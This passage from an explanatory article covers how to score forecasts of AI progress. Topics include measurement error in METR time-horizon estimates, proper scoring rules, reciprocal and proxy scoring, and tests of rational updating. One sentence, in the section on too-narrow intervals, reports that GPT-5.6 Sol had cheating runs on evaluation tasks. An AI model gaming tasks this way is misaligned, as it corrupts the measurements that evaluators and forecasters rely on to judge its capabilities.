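A better method is to build a distribution for each person and then combine the distributions. In a forum comment on a different set of AGI forecasts, Atkinson describes fitting a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to each forecast, then combining the curves by taking the geometric mean of the odds at each date. For the three panellists above, the geometric mean of the odds gives a 27% probability by 2050. A gamma distribution assumes the event will eventually happen, so if panellists allow for "never", each curve needs to be fitted to the dates conditional on the event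 happening, then multiplied by that person's probability that it happens at all.

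## Scoring a prediction against an uncertain measurement

The scores so far treat the reported outcome as the truth. But a time horizon is an estimate, and for the strongest models its 95% interval spans several doublings. A forecaster can predict either the number METR will publish or the model's true horizon, meaning the value METR would get with unlimited runs on unlimited tasks of the same kind. The two forecasts should differ even when they come from the same beliefs.

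Suppose someone's forecast for a model's true horizon is a normal distribution in doublings, with a median of 8 hours and a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings. She then thinks there is a 0.6% chance that the true horizon is at least 16 hours. If METR's measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.69 doublings, she should think there is a 10.5% chance that the published reading is at least 16 hours, because the error can raise the reading above 16 hours even when the true horizon is shorter.

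The wording of the question determines who has to allow for measurement error. If the question is about what METR will publish, as the 160-hour question is, forecasters have to widen their distributions. If it is about the true horizon, the scorer has to allow for the error. An organiser who leaves this unclear will get some forecasts of each kind and can't score them all fairly by one method.

### How noise penalises narrow forecasts

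Let the true value vary around its mean with standard deviation σ₀, and let the measurement add an independent error with standard deviation ω. A forecaster who gets the mean right and reports a standard deviation of σ has an expected log penalty, against the noisy reading, of

ln σ + (σ₀² + ω²)/(2σ²) + ½ ln 2π

The expected penalty is lowest when the reported width σ satisfies σ² = σ₀² + ω², where σ₀ is the honest width and ω is the standard deviation of the measurement error. The score therefore favours forecasting the measured value over the true one. With σ₀ at 0.4 and ω at 0.69, the best width to report is 0.80, twice the honest width. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.4 has an expected penalty of 1.99, while one who reports 1.0 has an expected penalty of 1.24. If both were scored against the true values, their expected penalties would be 0.50 and 1.00, so the measurement error reverses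 their order.

Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, warns that when observations contain errors, proper scores can favour forecasters who are worse at predicting the truth. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, tested this effect in simulation. They used each score to judge, from 1,000 observations at a time, whether a forecast was perfect. When the observations were noisy and the log score was not corrected for this, the test rejected the perfect forecast far too often, and did so more often as the noise increased.

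Yes/no questions have a simpler version of the problem. If the organiser records the wrong answer with probability ε, an event with probability p gets recorded as a yes with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. At an error rate of 3%, someone who believes an event is 99% likely gets the best expected log score by reporting about 96%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites error rates of 1% to 5% for questions resolved by an automated search tool. A constant error rate doesn't describe threshold questions about time horizons very well, because their errors occur mostly for models close to the threshold.

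### Adding the error to the forecast

The standard correction adds the measurement error to the forecast before scoring it. If the forecast for the true value has density f and the error has density φ, the forecast for the reading is

f̃(y) = ∫ f(x) φ(y − x) dx

The scorer then applies any proper rule to f̃ and the reading y. A forecaster who believes f about the true value must believe f̃ about the reading, so reporting f honestly still gives the best expected score. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives the proof. When the forecast and the measurement error are both normal, the standard deviation of f̃ is √(σ² + ω²). When a forecast consists of simulated outcomes, the scorer can add a random draw of the error to each one. Ben Bouallègue did this in 2020 at ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, to compare forecasts for areas many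 kilometres wide with readings from single weather stations.

Blurring the reading instead of the forecast produces an improper score, as Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization*. The scorer computes the penalty for each true value that could have produced the reading, then takes a weighted average. A forecaster scores best by reporting the widened forecast f̃, so an honest forecaster is penalized for the noise twice, once in the reading and again in the averaging.

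In an invented example, two forecasts both have a median of 8 hours. The narrow one has a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings and the wide one has a standard deviation of 1.0. The measurement is 16 hours, one doubling above that median, with a standard error of 0.69 doublings. This follows from a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which spans 2.69 doublings, or 3.92 standard errors.

| Method | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
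|---|---|---|
| Log score, error ignored | 3.13 | 1.42 |
| Log score, reading blurred (improper) | 4.62 | 1.66 |
| Log score, error added to forecast | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| CRPS, error ignored | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| CRPS, error added to forecast | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The narrow forecast appears to fail badly without the correction. Applying it makes the log scores almost equal, because a reading one doubling too high isn't surprising when the measurement is this imprecise.

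The CRPS gap was smaller to begin with. This agrees with Kleen's finding in *Scaling and measurement error sensitivity of scoring rules for distribution forecasts* (2024) that large measurement errors disturb CRPS rankings less than log score rankings. The CRPS is therefore safer for someone with no usable estimate of the error, though it still favours forecasts that are too wide.

In slides published by ECMWF (2007), a speaker at a weather workshop objected that adding measurement error to the forecasts treats it as the forecasters' mistake and makes their forecasts less informative. The correction does make good and bad forecasts harder to tell apart, but the measurement never contained enough information to separate them more clearly. The large gap between their uncorrected scores came mostly from ignoring the measurement error.

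### What the scorer has to know

Brehmer and Gneiting state the conditions for the correction: the error must be independent of the true value, must add to it, and must have a known distribution. Measuring the horizon in doublings largely satisfies the additivity condition, since an error that multiplies the horizon in hours adds to its logarithm. The other two conditions are harder to meet. The errors clearly grow with the horizon, so the scorer needs different values of ω for strong and weak models.

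The distribution is also lopsided. In the worked example, 16 hours is 0.91 doublings above the bottom of the interval and 1.78 below the top. Both forecasts were lower than the reading, so the penalty should depend on how easily a model with a shorter true horizon could have produced a reading of 16 hours. The lower half of the interval is the better guide to that, and on its own it implies an error of only 0.47 doublings. With that error, the corrected penalties are 1.76 for the narrow forecast and 1.43 for the wide one, which restores part of the gap between them.

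Weather services can estimate their measurement errors from separate data. Ben Bouallègue estimated his from a network with two to ten times as many stations as the one he used for scoring. AI forecasters have no second, denser set of time-horizon measurements to do the same with.

### Estimating the score against the truth

Adding the measurement error to the forecast makes the score proper, but doesn't make scores comparable between readings of different quality. For example, METR's interval for o3 covered 1.4 doublings and its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered 3.7. A forecaster whose standard deviation of 0.4 doublings is always exactly right would therefore have an expected corrected penalty of 0.80 for o3 and 1.44 for Claude Opus 4.6. Someone tracking her average over time would think she was getting worse. Comparing two forecasters on the same readings avoids this mistake.

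Ferro wanted a score that, on average, equals the score the forecast would have received against the true value. For a normal forecast with mean μ and a normal error, his corrected log score is

ln σ + [(y − μ)² − ω²]/(2σ²) + ½ ln 2π

This method subtracts the squared error expected from the instrument. The estimated penalty is 1.64 for the narrow forecast and 1.18 for the wide one. If the reading had been 8 hours, the estimates would have been −1.49 and 0.68. Because a single reading can change the narrow forecast's estimated penalty by more than three points, the method needs many readings before the average is reliable, and AI forecasting rarely has that many.

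Bessac and Naveau use a steadier estimate. They average the ordinary score over the possible true values, weighting each by how likely it is given the reading. For wind speeds at a station in Wisconsin in January 2012, ignoring the measurement error gave an average log penalty of 1.97 and their method gave 1.81, against an ideal of 1.76. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.52 to 1.15.

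Unlike the improper blurring above, their method also uses a prior distribution for the truth, which a weather service can take from its records. In AI forecasting, that prior is what the forecasters disagree about. If the scorer's prior matches the wide forecast in the worked example, the penalties are 2.44 for the narrow forecast and 1.31 for the wide one. If it matches the narrow forecast, the penalties are 0.57 and 1.01. The choice of prior can decide which forecast scores better, so adding the error to each forecast is the better default here.

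### The Claude Mythos Preview reading

METR's May 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's suite had few tasks that long, and it posted a notice the day it added the model that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Two published estimates of Claude Mythos's time horizon differ by about a factor of five. Before METR's evaluation, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted a horizon of about 16 hours by relating 19 models' general capability scores to their measured horizons. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours.

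A scorer can treat the reading as a lower bound and use only the probability that the forecast, with the error added, gave to readings above it. With a limit L of 16 hours, the full rule is

−ln f̃(y) if the reading y is below L, and −ln(1 − F̃(L)) otherwise

This applies the method for censored dates to a horizon. The measurement error still belongs in the forecast, because the interval extends down to 8.5 hours and the true horizon could therefore be below 16 hours.

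The alternative is to use the penalty −ln(F(55) − F(8.5)), the negative log of the probability that the forecast for the true value gave to the whole interval. The table compares the two methods on the forecasts from the worked example and on the two published estimates, using an assumed standard deviation of 1 doubling for the published estimates. Penalties are comparable only within a column.

| Median and standard deviation | Reading of at least 16 hours | True value between 8.5 and 55 hours |
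|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, 0.4 doublings | 2.25 | 0.88 |
| 8 hours, 1.0 doubling | 1.58 | 0.77 |
| 16 hours, 1.0 doubling | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 87 hours, 1.0 doubling | 0.02 | 1.37 |

The 87-hour forecast scores best under the first method, which treats the measurement as a lower bound, and worst under the second, which uses the interval. A lower bound can't count against a high forecast, so 870 hours would have scored even better. The interval does count against high forecasts, but its upper end comes from the range where METR says its measurements are unreliable, so it seems wrong to penalise a forecaster heavily on that basis.

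Scoring against the interval is also technically flawed because it treats the measurement error as equally likely to take any value within the interval's width and never to fall outside it. A true horizon of 54 hours then counts as fully compatible with the reading and one of 56 hours as impossible. The implied error has a standard deviation of 0.78 doublings instead of 0.69, which gives forecasters a mild incentive to report distributions that are too narrow. Giving credit for the probability inside the interval, without taking its logarithm, is worse. Brehmer and Gneiting trace that method to the improper linear score and show that their general repair for improper scores doesn't work on it.

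The lower-bound method is the best of these, provided the limit is fixed before the reading. If a tester could turn any reading into a lower bound after seeing it, an absurdly high forecast would always score best. METR published its notice and its Mythos reading together, so forecasters in April couldn't have known the limit, though those forecasting later models on the same suite could.

Declaring the question unresolved would avoid these choices, but it would discard evidence against the lowest forecasts and reintroduce the bias that comes from voiding questions. A scorer who prefers to wait for a measurement on longer tasks can publish the lower-bound score in the meantime and label it provisional.

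### What a different statistical model changes

The measured horizon also depends on the curve used to calculate it from successes and failures. In their October 2026 study of METR's data, Fithian and Drew Nguyen compared two new models with a version of METR's method that gives every AI system's curve the same steepness. METR had already tried this version, which did better than METR's original method on 11 of the study's 12 measures.

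The baseline assumes difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Model 1 replaces the line with a flexible curve that all systems share. Model 2 also estimates a separate difficulty for each task, and lets related tasks be harder or easier as a group and repeated runs of one system on the same task resemble each other.

They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12 measures, which combine four proper scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. For most individual systems, the difference was not clearly distinguishable from zero, and much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new horizon estimates in that range fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the three models' curves nearly coincide,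 so a forecast about the frontier would score about the same with any of them.

The study also suggests that METR's plot may show something slightly different from a horizon. Model 2 gives each system a general ability score and converts it to a horizon by finding the human time at which tasks reach the corresponding difficulty. When Fithian and Nguyen rescaled the ability scores without that conversion, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), and more closely than Model 2's own horizons did. Someone who forecasts "the true horizon" therefore has to specify which quantity they mean, because a perfect forecast of one would miss the other wherever the conversion is far from linear.

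The shape of the curve that converts ability to a time horizon also affects measurement error. Near any given length, the error in the horizon, measured in doublings, is roughly the error in ability divided by the slope of the curve. Where the curve is nearly flat, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, a small error in ability becomes a large error in the horizon. The study's tasks go up to 30 hours, and it finds no reason why longer tasks must follow the same pattern. The error in a 160-hour reading could therefore be much larger or smaller than today's intervals suggest.

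They list five questions to ask about the validity of any such measure. They assume favourable answers to the first three, including whether the tasks represent real work and whether human time is measured well. They test only whether human time predicts AI success and whether equal jumps in the horizon mean the same thing everywhere. Human time predicts success well across the suite, and the only exception they report is the flat stretch. Their better scores are evidence of a better description of METR's tasks, but don't show how well those tasks represent other work.

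### When the reported interval is too narrow

The estimates outside METR's intervals suggest that an interval usually covers only the error from having a limited sample of tasks and runs, and assumes the rest of the method is right. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs as failures instead of discarding them changed its horizon by 2.65 doublings, about the width of the whole interval for Mythos Preview.

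Errors in the human task times also add uncertainty, and they can shift the measurements of all strong models at once. Fithian and Nguyen report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Repeated runs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Under the baseline model, if runs were independent, a system would get the same result on every attempt at a task in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs, for example, six attempts would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Treating all six as independent would make the interval too narrow. Calculating the interval by resampling whole tasks or families largely avoids the problem.

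A scorer can allow for independent extra error by adding its variance to ω². In the worked example, an extra error of 0.4 doublings raises the total error from 0.69 to 0.80. The narrow forecast then scores 1.43 and the wide one 1.47, so the narrow forecast is now ahead. With an error of 0.47, it was behind by 0.33. If the order changes within a plausible range of errors, the scorer should publish results for the whole range and call the comparison undecided.

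## Judging long-range forecasts that have not resolved

A forecast that AGI will arrive around 2050 has no outcome to score yet. An interim score can cover the years that have passed without AGI, but it barely distinguishes between forecasters who all expected a long wait. Deciding whom to believe now therefore requires other evidence, such as how accurate forecasters were on nearer questions, how closely they agree with other good forecasters, and whether they revise their forecasts consistently.

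### Accuracy on nearer questions

Trusting a forecaster's long-range forecasts because she did well on resolved questions assumes that her success came more from skill than luck, and that the same skill works on questions decades away. Nobody can check the second assumption until those questions resolve. Researchers can do a weaker check now by testing whether more accurate forecasters lean towards one view of the long run.

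The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 experts and skilled forecasters about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore doesn't help to choose between high and low estimates of the risk by 2100.

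Skill may still carry over, because accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Forecasters could also do well on many of the questions just by expecting little change. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and accuracy over that longer period may be more informative.

A more basic difficulty is that people who disagree about the distant future may agree about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the tournament's strong proponents of AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Near-term outcomes therefore give little evidence about whether they or their opponents are right. Suppose two forecasters give AGI by 2035 a 50% and a 10% chance, but give a 2027 milestone a 60% and a 55% chance. Reaching the milestone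 would favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 60/55, or 1.09. Ten independent milestones like this, all reached, would favour her by a factor of only 2.4. A single milestone to which they gave 80% and 40% would favour her by a factor of 2.

The 2025 AI Digest survey gave a similar result. According to Epoch AI, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later had +0.059 (higher is better). The gap is tiny, since individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.39). The groups could still differ in forecasting skill, because these results cover only one year of questions.

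The groups' forecasts differed somewhat, with the 2030 group tending to expect higher benchmark scores. But Epoch points out that some people have late timelines because they doubt that benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI. They can expect both rapid benchmark gains and a long wait for human-level AI, so a high score is not evidence against their timelines.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends asking about clusters of early-warning indicators, each closely tied to the long-run outcome but only weakly correlated with the others. Forecasters also need to disagree about the indicators, or the answers won't show whose forecasts are better. For an unprecedented event, though, how closely an indicator is tied to the outcome is a matter of judgment. Organisers can at least record that judgment in advance by asking each forecaster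 how probable the outcome is if the indicator occurs and if it doesn't.

### Predicting other forecasters' predictions

Instead of waiting for the outcome, an organiser can score forecasters against one another. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose the following method:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate.
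2. The members of each team research the question and share what they find.
3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organiser pays each forecaster a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between her prediction and that median.
5. The organiser pools the predictions and uses their median as the answer to the original question.

The method relies on each forecaster expecting the other team to work hard and reason well. Her best guess about their answer is then her best guess about the truth. But if she expects them to be lazy, she should be lazy too. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. If the prize requires matching answers, nobody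 gains by departing from any of these agreements. Only the agreement on 500 million holds if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

Reciprocal scoring also handles private information poorly. A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't can expect to score better by leaving it out of her prediction. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will probably find it anyway. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument holds for an obscure article but not for an unreleased model's results, which outsiders can't look up. Reciprocal scoring could therefore discourage employees of AI companies from using their inside knowledge.

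The main experimental evidence comes from 1,284 online participants who answered ten questions in June 2021, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups. One group could win prizes for being close to the outcome, another for being close to a panel of 17 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), and the third by lottery. The table shows each group's median error, standardised against the lottery group. Lower values are better.

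| Basis of the prize | Error of the median forecast | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

On the first measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40). On the second it did slightly worse (p = 0.03), but that measure is hard to interpret because it is improper and biased towards narrow forecasts. It adds up the squared distances from the outcome to each of a forecaster's five percentiles, so she does best by setting all five to the same number. The reciprocal group did give wider ranges on some questions. For new cases in India, the median answers for the lowest and highest percentiles were about 132,000 cases apart in that group and 84,000 in the group scored on outcomes.

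The experiment is good evidence that people will make an effort when the prize depends on other people's judgment. But its questions resolved within a month, and participants could look up plenty of recent data. People forecasting what AI will be able to do in 2040 have much less information to work from.

### How agreement can reward a shared error

Suppose every forecaster has the same error c, plus an individual error. A member of team A then predicts θ + c + e_A, where θ is the truth, and team B's median is θ + c + e_B. Her penalty is

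(θ + c + e_A − θ − c − e_B)² = (e_A − e_B)²

The shared error cancels, so two teams that are both ten years too late can score perfectly.

In Karger and colleagues' second study, the forecasters agreed closely but greatly underestimated total deaths from COVID-19. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many American deaths from the disease each of 13 policies would prevent that year. The teams' rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. The pooled median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. The forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by late September.

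Agreement about the ranking may still be useful, since estimating a policy's relative effect is different from estimating the total. But nobody can observe what would have happened under each policy, so evidence that the ranking was right is only indirect. Shared error is a real risk for AI forecasts, since experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament both underestimated AI progress. A reciprocal score would not have revealed that error.

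The incentive can also create some of the agreement. Karger and colleagues give a model in which a forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize, and her best report is simply what her own evidence suggests. The model assumes that forecasters have no shared starting estimate. If they do have one, the result changes. Let w be the weight that a forecaster's own evidence deserves against the shared estimate, α how much she cares about the truth and π how much she cares about the prize. If everyone reasons in the same way, she gives her own evidence a weight of

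αw / (α + π(1 − w))

Suppose a forecaster's own research points to 2033 and a well-known trend points to 2029. If the two deserve equal weight, her honest forecast is 2031. If she cares equally about being accurate and about winning a prize for matching other forecasters, the weight on her own research falls from a half to a third, and she reports about 2030. If she cares only about the prize, that weight falls to zero and she repeats the trend's date. A published chart that every AI forecaster has seen is this kind of shared starting point.

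Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the strong proponents of AI risk in the 2022 tournament overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. A reciprocal score would penalise that mistake even if the proponents turned out to be right about AI.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such scores a "silver standard" and recommend pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one. Organisers can test the method without waiting decades by doing the same for short-range questions and checking whether forecasters who predict their peers' forecasts well also predict outcomes well. However, errors shared by all forecasters may be larger on long-range questions.

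### Scoring against a trusted aggregate

In proxy scoring, forecasters report their own probabilities as usual, and the organiser uses an aggregate forecast q in place of the outcome. For a forecast p, the penalty is

(p − q)²

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) shows that this score is proper if the aggregate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true probability. The expected penalty is (p − E[q])² plus the variance of q, so the best report is always the expected aggregate. If the aggregate is ten points too low on average, the best report is also ten points too low.

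Their aggregate is an average of forecasts that they push towards 0 or 1. For an average ȳ it is

q = ȳ² / (ȳ² + (1 − ȳ)²)

which turns 70% into 84%. When forecasters hold different pieces of evidence that point the same way, the combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them has. If they all hold the same evidence, the average needs no adjustment. AI forecasters mostly study the same benchmarks and the same few charts, so pushing their average towards the extremes would probably make it overconfident.

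Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on 98 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. They compared 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 questions in common. They estimate that, with 30 questions, proxy scores picked the better forecaster 73% of the time and outcome-based scores 82%. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores were slightly better, presumably because a probability is less noisy than a yes-or-no outcome. That is encouraging for AI forecasting, where few questions have resolved, but the tournament's questions closed within a year and its crowd was good at forecasting them.

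The method penalises people who are right when the crowd is wrong. If the aggregate is 20%, forecasts of 60% and 25% receive proxy penalties of 0.16 and 0.0025. If the event then happens, their Brier penalties are 0.16 and 0.56. Proxy scores are useful for finding careless forecasters, but they can't show whether a dissenter is right when the crowd's accuracy is in doubt, as it is for AI timelines.

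### How much a forecast should move

A person's forecast history also provides evidence. Someone whose probability swings widely for years without becoming more certain is probably overreacting to news. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn this idea into a test. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. If a forecaster updates rationally from correct starting beliefs, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

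The proof is short. For a revision from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals

(2p − 1)(p − p′)

A rational forecaster can't predict the direction of her next revision, so the expected value of p′ is p, and the expected value of the whole expression is zero. The expression is positive when a forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away.

For a forecaster who goes from 20% to 50%, then to 30% and 60%, the calculation is:

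| Revision | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.30 |

Her uncertainty has risen by 0.08, so her excess movement is 0.30. This looks suspicious but proves little, because the equality holds only on average. For example, someone forecasting the probability that two coin tosses both land heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, she moves to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. If it is tails, she moves to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, but half of the possible histories show excess movement.

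If a forecaster who starts at 20% updates rationally, expected movement over the whole life of the question is 0.16. Since movement can't be negative, it can reach 0.22 in at most 0.16/0.22, or 73%, of cases, so a movement of 0.22 is far too small to reject rational updating. Rejecting it at the 5% level from one history by this argument would require a movement above 3.2. Tests that pool many histories are more powerful, but Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in a working version of the paper, advise using their standard test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 14 histories like the one in the table.

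They applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters whose predictions moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal trait. After they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise from prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, movement was close to the reduction in uncertainty.

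*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. AI forecasters see frequent model releases and benchmark scores, most of which are weak evidence about dates decades away. They may therefore revise too much in ordinary months and too little when something important happens, and the two errors would partly cancel in the test.

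Consistent revisions don't make a forecast accurate. A forecaster who stays at 1% for ten years and one who stays at 90% both have no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, so both pass the consistency test until the question resolves.

The test also needs probabilities for a fixed event. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, such as mean arrival dates, could come from a rational forecaster, because a large revision is reasonable if she was uncertain enough. To test a forecaster who predicts dates, analysts need the variance of her forecast at each revision, or her probability for a fixed deadline such as the end of 2030.

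### Why median dates drift later

A forecaster's median date should often move later even if she learns nothing except that the event hasn't happened yet. If her original forecast is F and the event hasn't happened by time t, her new median is the date s at which

F(s) = (1 + F(t)) / 2

The exponential forecasts scored earlier assume a constant hazard, so their medians move one day later for every day without the event. For the forecaster who expected an average wait of eight years, the median is always about 5.5 years away. These repeated postponements follow from the original forecast, though critics may take them as a sign of failure. The postponements also look one-sided because only the event's arrival could have offset them, and that would have ended the series.

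Metaculus's question about when the first "weakly general AI" will appear shows how hard such a drift is to interpret. Between copies of the question from 31 August 2025 and 26 July 2026, which are 329 days apart, the community's median moved 492 days later, from 19 April 2027 to 23 August 2028. Under a constant hazard, the median would move one day later for each day that passed without such an AI, which accounts for 329 of those days and leaves 163 unexplained. The median wait grew from 596 to 759 days, so the implied hazard fell by about a fifth.

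A different starting distribution would change this conclusion completely. For three forecasts that all have a median of 19 April 2027, the table shows how far the median would have moved if the only news had been that the event hadn't happened. In the narrow and wide forecasts, the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed.

| Forecast on 31 August 2025 | Middle 50% of dates | Chance of the event by 26 July 2026 | Move in the median if it hasn't happened |
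|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | December 2026 to August 2027 | 2% | 5 days |
| Constant hazard | May 2026 to December 2028 | 32% | 329 days |
| Wide | April 2026 to October 2029 | 33% | 492 days |

If the community's distribution looked like the wide forecast, the passage of time explains the entire move. If it looked like the narrow one, nearly all of the move came from forecasters changing their minds. The medians alone aren't enough to tell which case applies, so they don't show that forecasters came to expect slower progress, let alone that the earlier forecast was bad.

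Augenblick and Rabin's test can't settle the matter either, because its formula for excess movement always gives zero for a revision that starts at 50%, whatever the new probability is. The probability that the event happens by 19 April 2027 was 50% in August 2025, by the definition of a median. Under a constant hazard, that probability should have fallen to 27% by July 2026 with no other news, and a median wait of 759 days implies 22%. The difference of five percentage points looks much smaller than a delay of 492 days.

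The community median may also have moved because new people joined or because some members updated and others didn't, even if nobody learned anything about AI. To separate these effects, an analyst would need the full distribution on both dates and the revisions of people who forecast on both.

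## Comparing forecasters on few and related outcomes

Once some questions have resolved, an organiser can compare forecasters on outcomes. But it is easy to mistake luck for skill, because AI forecasting has few outcomes and one year of fast or slow progress can affect most of them at once.

### A fair comparison

To compare two forecasters, an organiser should:

1. Give both the same questions.
2. Score the forecasts each had in place on the same date.
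3. Name a baseline forecast before anyone knows the outcomes, and score it too.
4. Subtract one forecaster's penalty from the other's on each question.
5. Average the differences and report the standard error, which for n independent questions is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n.

Subtracting one forecaster's score from another's on the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which ranks forecasters who chose their own questions, warns that raw Brier scores favour people who pick easy ones.

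In this invented example, Ann expects faster AI progress than Ben on every question.

| Question | Ann | Ben | Outcome | Ann's Brier score | Ben's Brier score | Ann minus Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | No | 0.16 | 0.09 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | No | 0.36 | 0.16 | +0.20 |
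| Average | | | | 0.132 | 0.150 | −0.018 |

Ann leads by 0.018, but the standard error is 0.067. With five differences, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from −0.20 to 0.17, so the lead could easily be luck.

The organiser could have predicted this. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before looking at the outcomes, whether the expected amount of data would be enough to distinguish the forecasts. Even if Ann's probabilities were exactly right and the questions were independent, her expected lead would be only 0.034, with a standard error of 0.070.

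### Skill scores and baselines

A skill score expresses a forecaster's average penalty relative to the baseline's:

Skill = 1 − (average penalty / baseline's average penalty)

Here higher is better. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. With Ben as the baseline, Ann's skill is 12%, but her lead may be luck. The formula suits the Brier score and the CRPS, but the log score for continuous quantities can be negative, so a plain difference is better there.

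A forecast's skill score depends heavily on the baseline. In AI, "no change" is easy to beat because the records keep rising. In the earlier backtest on Claude Opus 4.5, the seven-month trend gave 136 minutes and "no change" gave 56, while the measured value was 289. If forecasts are scored as single numbers on a log scale, a forecast of 200 minutes has a skill of 78% against no change and 51% against the trend. The recent trend is the more demanding baseline, provided the organiser fixes its window, data vintage and width in advance. For yes/no questions, the organiser can use the share of similar past questions that resolved yes.

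The organiser should divide the forecaster's average penalty by the baseline's, not average a separate ratio for each question. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, warns that a skill score can become improper when the baseline isn't uniform and its score depends on the outcomes. For example, a baseline of 20% has a penalty of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Dividing by those penalties makes the same error count 16 times as much when the event doesn't happen. Someone who believes the event has a 50% chance would then get the best expected score by reporting 6%.

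MacKay also concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events. A rise in skill from one year's AI questions to the next could come from easier questions or a weaker baseline.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose every event in a set has a true probability of 70%. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22, a difference of 0.01. On any one question, though, the better forecaster gains 0.07 if the event happens and loses 0.13 if it doesn't, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.092. The expected lead equals 1.96 standard errors when

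0.01 = 1.96 × 0.092 / √n

which gives an n of about 320 independent questions. In general, if p is the true probability and the other forecast is off by δ,

n = 1.96² × 4p(1 − p) / δ²

A forecast of 50% would take only about 81 questions to distinguish from 70%, and one of 40% about 36.

With 320 questions, the test would detect the better forecaster only about half the time, because the observed lead is about as likely to fall short of its expected value as to exceed it. To detect the difference 80% of the time, the organiser would need about 660 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the chance of detection in its sample-size formula for comparing language models.

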